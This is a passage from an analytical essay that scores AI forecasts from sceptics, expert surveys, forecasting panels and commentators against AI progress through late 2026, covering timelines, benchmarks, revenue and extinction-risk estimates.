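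AI has now solved famous problems that had defeated expert mathematicians for decades, which is evidence against other parts of the view. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would far outperform people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and Narayanan wrote in January that much of his work assumes superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Mathematics could still be a special case, but it is a much larger one than chess.

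Their view of software has had to change more. The 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest and unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. By November 2026, METR had found that the best agents succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person a work week.

In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had published neither the code nor any check for copying. But they acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This is a large concession, because a long task gives an unreliable agent many chances to fail.

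Adoption inside AI companies has also been fast. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within a few months. These companies have expert staff, work that is easy to test and no regulator to satisfy, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. But it does show that reorganising work doesn't always take decades.

The software industry still employs people, as the thesis predicts. One of the 2026 essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* is titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". The prediction that AI won't replace them is bold, but it has no end date, so it can only ever be proved wrong.

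### Sceptics who bet against the models

Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that "we're not AI skeptics". Other critics doubt the technology itself, and their predictions have generally been less accurate.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in the *New York Times* in 2025 that AI's persistent errors might explain its disappointing profits. He advised companies to "stop focusing so heavily on these one-size-fits-all tools" and build specialised ones. He cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies' AI trials had brought little or no return. Understanding AI found that the 95% figure referred to custom-built business tools, while 40% of trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use. The study was therefore evidence against his advice. The growth in AI revenue since then has also come largely from general-purpose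 models. Marcus also cited an estimate that AI companies' revenue would fall $800 billion short by the end of 2030, which can't be checked yet.

In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check, which AI now does well. Others include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and reliably producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus could easily win, because AI needs to fail only three tasks. But a win would show only that AI still had some important weaknesses, and an AI that writes mediocre screenplays might still be able to automate AI research.

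In 2025 the writer Ed Zitron made a more dramatic prediction, that OpenAI would collapse within a few years because its models could never earn enough to cover the cost of running them. OpenAI is still growing, but that period has not ended, and a company can lose money on hundreds of millions of customers. Even a collapse would be evidence mostly about OpenAI's finances, because other companies could still run the models.

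### Research that needs no outside customers

People who expect a takeoff argue that AI differs from electricity. A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for motors, architects and trained workers, but an AI company can use its own model on its own computers the day training ends. Electric motors didn't design better motors, but if an AI model improves the next one, invention can speed up while hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to buy the last version.

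Kapoor and Narayanan's main answer is that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. They argue that to become good at medicine or running a business, AI needs knowledge that nobody has written down, and that some of it can come only from experiments on people or organisations. They expect societies to limit how fast those experiments go. Narayanan also argued in July that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

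That answer is convincing about jobs and new medicines, but less so about AI research, hacking and mathematics, where AI can practise on computers and learn quickly whether it has succeeded. A company could build an AI that is superhuman at all three before most firms have adapted to today's models. A shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow the company, but slow adoption by other firms would do so only by reducing the revenue that pays for its computers.

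They also doubt that AI can yet do the research. "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an August 2026 essay, is based on two case studies. Its conclusion agrees with METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations, and doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers well-specified tasks. But this limitation may not last two years, and METR also found that models had improved at designing evaluations within a year.

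If a company automated its research in 2027, Kapoor and Narayanan would expect its next models to improve quickly on tests that a computer can grade, but to need years of experience in each industry to become dependable there. The other side would expect the models to become good at unfamiliar work quickly, without that experience. If that happened, the comparison with electricity would fail for product development, before most businesses had begun to adopt the models.

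## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters, scored against events

Kokotajlo, Christiano and Narayanan publish forecasts because they hold strong views about AI. Surveys also reach people who would never publish their own forecasts, and enough time has passed to check some of their answers. Most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### How survey answers become a date

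AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. It writes to researchers who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work such as surgery and wiring houses, so the definition is harder to meet than TED-AI. AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines could do every occupation.

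AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest round, which the project held in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its main results. These are the years by which each round gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
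| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These years are calculated from the respondents' answers, and no respondent necessarily gave any of them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the calculation for the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The researchers fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If there were only two respondents, and one gave a 90% chance by 2040 and the other 10%, the average would reach 50% in 2040, although the first expects the event much earlier and the second much later.

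The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers imply a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's imply the same chance within 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% answered 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years answered only 30%.

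Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date in the 2023 survey 69 years later. The two events should be close together, since machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They note that people in the occupations group first had to consider several specific jobs and think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to obstacles. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI to be better than people at everything and then go largely unused for generations.

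Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the method of combining them also matters. The table compares the original method with one that pools both questions and takes the median curve instead of the average. (Adamczewski's recalculation of the occupations date gives 2110 instead of 2116.)

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
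| Every occupation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the average, and cares more about showing how much the researchers disagree. In the pooled analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. A newspaper that reports only "2047" leaves out both this disagreement and the choice of question.

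The averaged forecast in the 2023 survey gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2027 figure is surprisingly high given the later date, partly because a minority of respondents gave very early dates. Among those who gave a probability for the next ten years, the mean was 18% and the median was 10%.

Few respondents expected a fast takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would within thirty years. Someone who accepted the two-year estimate and gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 would put the chance of both at 1%, and superintelligence could still arrive as late as 2029. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 at about one in three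 if nobody slows down.

### Extinction estimates and who answers

AI Impacts also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so the difference came from the wording.

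The median for the general version doubled to 10% in December 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that worried activists produced the result, although it can't rule out every kind of bias. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

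The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find researchers to survey. These researchers are also the first to see the strongest models.

### The mathematics forecast

AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, which makes its surveys easier to score. In 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem in 27 years. The example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey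 was about 2054.

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it came less than two years after AI Impacts collected the forecast, and about 28 years earlier than forecast. The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading company could build an AI to do it in under a year, so by that definition the error is slightly larger. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

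The 2054 date also conflicts with the rest of the survey. The same group gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task, including mathematics, by 2042. Individual respondents may have been consistent, since each saw only a few of the questions. But anyone who quoted 2042 as the experts' view could have found a date twelve years later in the same survey for one small part of that achievement.

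Other forecasters did little better. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for the same outcome by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave 7% by December 2027, and explains that solving hard problems with known answers had seemed a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the wave of results, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

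In 2023, researchers gave later dates than they had in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The misses therefore don't come from a consistent tendency to predict dates that are too late, which a reader could correct by subtracting a fixed number of years.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagree about the risk of human extinction could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive written arguments.

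After months of discussion, the two groups still disagreed widely. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites the tournament's extinction estimate as "near 3 per cent" but omits the superforecasters' figure, which was about one-eighth as high.

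The participants also answered short-range questions, which the institute checked in 2025. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question are 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

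The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated progress on the olympiad and on three other tests, which covered mathematics problems, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The experts came closer than the superforecasters.

An extinction estimate combines a view of when AI will become very capable with a view of what happens afterwards. The olympiad result tests only the first, so it doesn't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. A superforecaster who expected superintelligence in 2090 has good reason to raise a low estimate, but one who already expected it in 2050 and thought people would keep control has much less reason to do so. Across all its short-range questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found no clear link between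 people's accuracy and the size of their extinction estimates.

The tournament's figures are also hard to compare with forecasts for the next two years, because most of the risk would fall in the years when AI first becomes able to take over. Someone who moves those years forward to 2027 has to move most of the risk forward too. Dividing a 3% risk evenly over the rest of the century gives less than 0.1% for any two-year period, which would be too low for that person's forecast.

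### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey shows only what people believed when they took it. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month and will run until 2028. Its roughly 340 experts are computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers. Only about 20 of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

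LEAP found hardly any difference between the forecasts of its expert groups, although economists have a reputation for doubting fast AI progress and AI company staff for expecting it. People within each group disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

**Code.** In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved one each but three different problems between them. With so few problems, the score is a noisy measure of ability. But Todd puts the best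 score by the end of 2025 at 53%, so the forecast was far too low even allowing for some luck.

**FrontierMath** is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought AI would have practically mastered it by the end of 2030. Todd, again more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

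**Time horizons.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a forecasting round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the round began, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

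Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. Progress had been faster than that since 2024. The experts' median forecast for an 8-hour horizon was 2030, which implies even slower progress. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the horizon would have reached 8 hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every four. The experts must have expected progress to slow down sharply, or METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure it. Superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon sooner than the experts this time, with a median of 2028.

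In the same round, LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

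These dates are conditional, and leaving out the condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is. An expert with those numbers gives AGI a 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. By 2039 it is 20%, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The two groups define the milestone slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

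LEAP's experts had changed their views very little since summer 2025. Their average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, where electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The round took place before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel's views may have changed again since.

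### titotal's correction

The institute at first misreported LEAP's best-known number. It had described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own. The institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

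LEAP had actually asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality in December 2030. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, and another commenter pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else will choose something slower. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but the first is sure the rapid scenario will lose.

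A scenario can also be the closest match without coming true. If AI had done most of what the rapid scenario describes but cured no cancers, panellists might still choose that scenario over the slower ones. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording, so the figure now refers to what panellists will say. Nobody can work out from the experts' answers how likely they thought the rapid scenario was.

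The AGI question also depends on a future vote, but it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so its answers really are probabilities. They still reflect what experts expect other experts to say, and a panel that is slow to recognise AGI would make the date later.

### People who expected fast progress

The survey of 421 people that Epoch AI reviewed drew a very different crowd. The AI Digest, which ran it, recruited mostly through social media and its own newsletter. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Around the start of 2025 they predicted the best scores for the end of the year:

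| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The scores in the second column include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. Some respondents answered before the survey's reference figures included it. Even so, respondents were almost exactly right about two tests and too optimistic about one. They badly underestimated only Cybench, partly because some thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

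The respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had included an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. By contrast, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

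Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, even though AI advanced quickly that year. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differed by decades, mainly because Erdil thought test scores were a much weaker sign of how close AI was to doing people's work than Lifland did. More benchmark results can't settle this kind of disagreement, but evidence from real work can, such as whether AI companies need fewer researchers or whether agents finish projects without help.

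### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own formal ones as a LEAP panellist. These are the main numbers outside mathematics:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours already in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
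| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading companies' annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Open, possibly too high |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In Todd's comparison, *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, since events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

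The evidence that nearly everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress is much stronger than the evidence for ranking the groups by accuracy. Superforecasters clearly did worse than experts on the 2022 tournament's AI questions. On LEAP, however, the two groups usually give similar answers, and in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes.

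Todd's assessment of company leaders is also generous. His rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted within six months happened in six to 18 months. That can be three times as long as predicted, and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code took longer than that. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, which Todd doesn't claim, something that leaders expected in two years would take two to six, a range that includes both an imminent takeoff and one in the 2030s.

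Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a test is new, raising the score from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement in the AI as raising it from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain may mean that large ones are close. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

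### How far the record reaches

There are fewer independent tests in this record than there are questions. The forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and the Millennium Prize problems all depended on whether progress would stay on its faster path. Someone who guessed wrong about that would have missed all four. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them is worth about

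*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than 2. The people who look best after such a period include some who understood AI well and some who always predict fast progress. Only a period in which progress slowed down would separate them.

Forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much its makers would earn, but most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Raising every forecast because AI succeeded at mathematics earlier than expected would therefore have made the employment forecasts worse. For forecasts of an AI takeover, though, AI's abilities matter much more than its effect on employment.

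This gives some reason to move the median expert's dates for automated research earlier, but doesn't show how much earlier. The median LEAP expert predicted an 80% time horizon for December that AI nearly reached in May, an error of about seven months. Moving AGI from the 2050s to 2027 would require a correction of decades, and nobody has tested whether errors on one-year questions grow in that proportion over longer periods.

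The record contains almost no forecasts of catastrophe that can be scored. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. IDM gives the deadline for that forecast as 2030. The experts judged that five types would stay above 10% even with practical countermeasures. The researchers warn against adding the probabilities because the categories overlap.

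That study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, so an expert could expect AI to cause several such events and still think a takeover very unlikely. It should be clear by 2030 whether losses on that scale have happened, though investigators may disagree about how much of the damage AI caused. Accurately forecasting a $100 billion fraud or cyberattack would be little evidence that the same person can forecast extinction.
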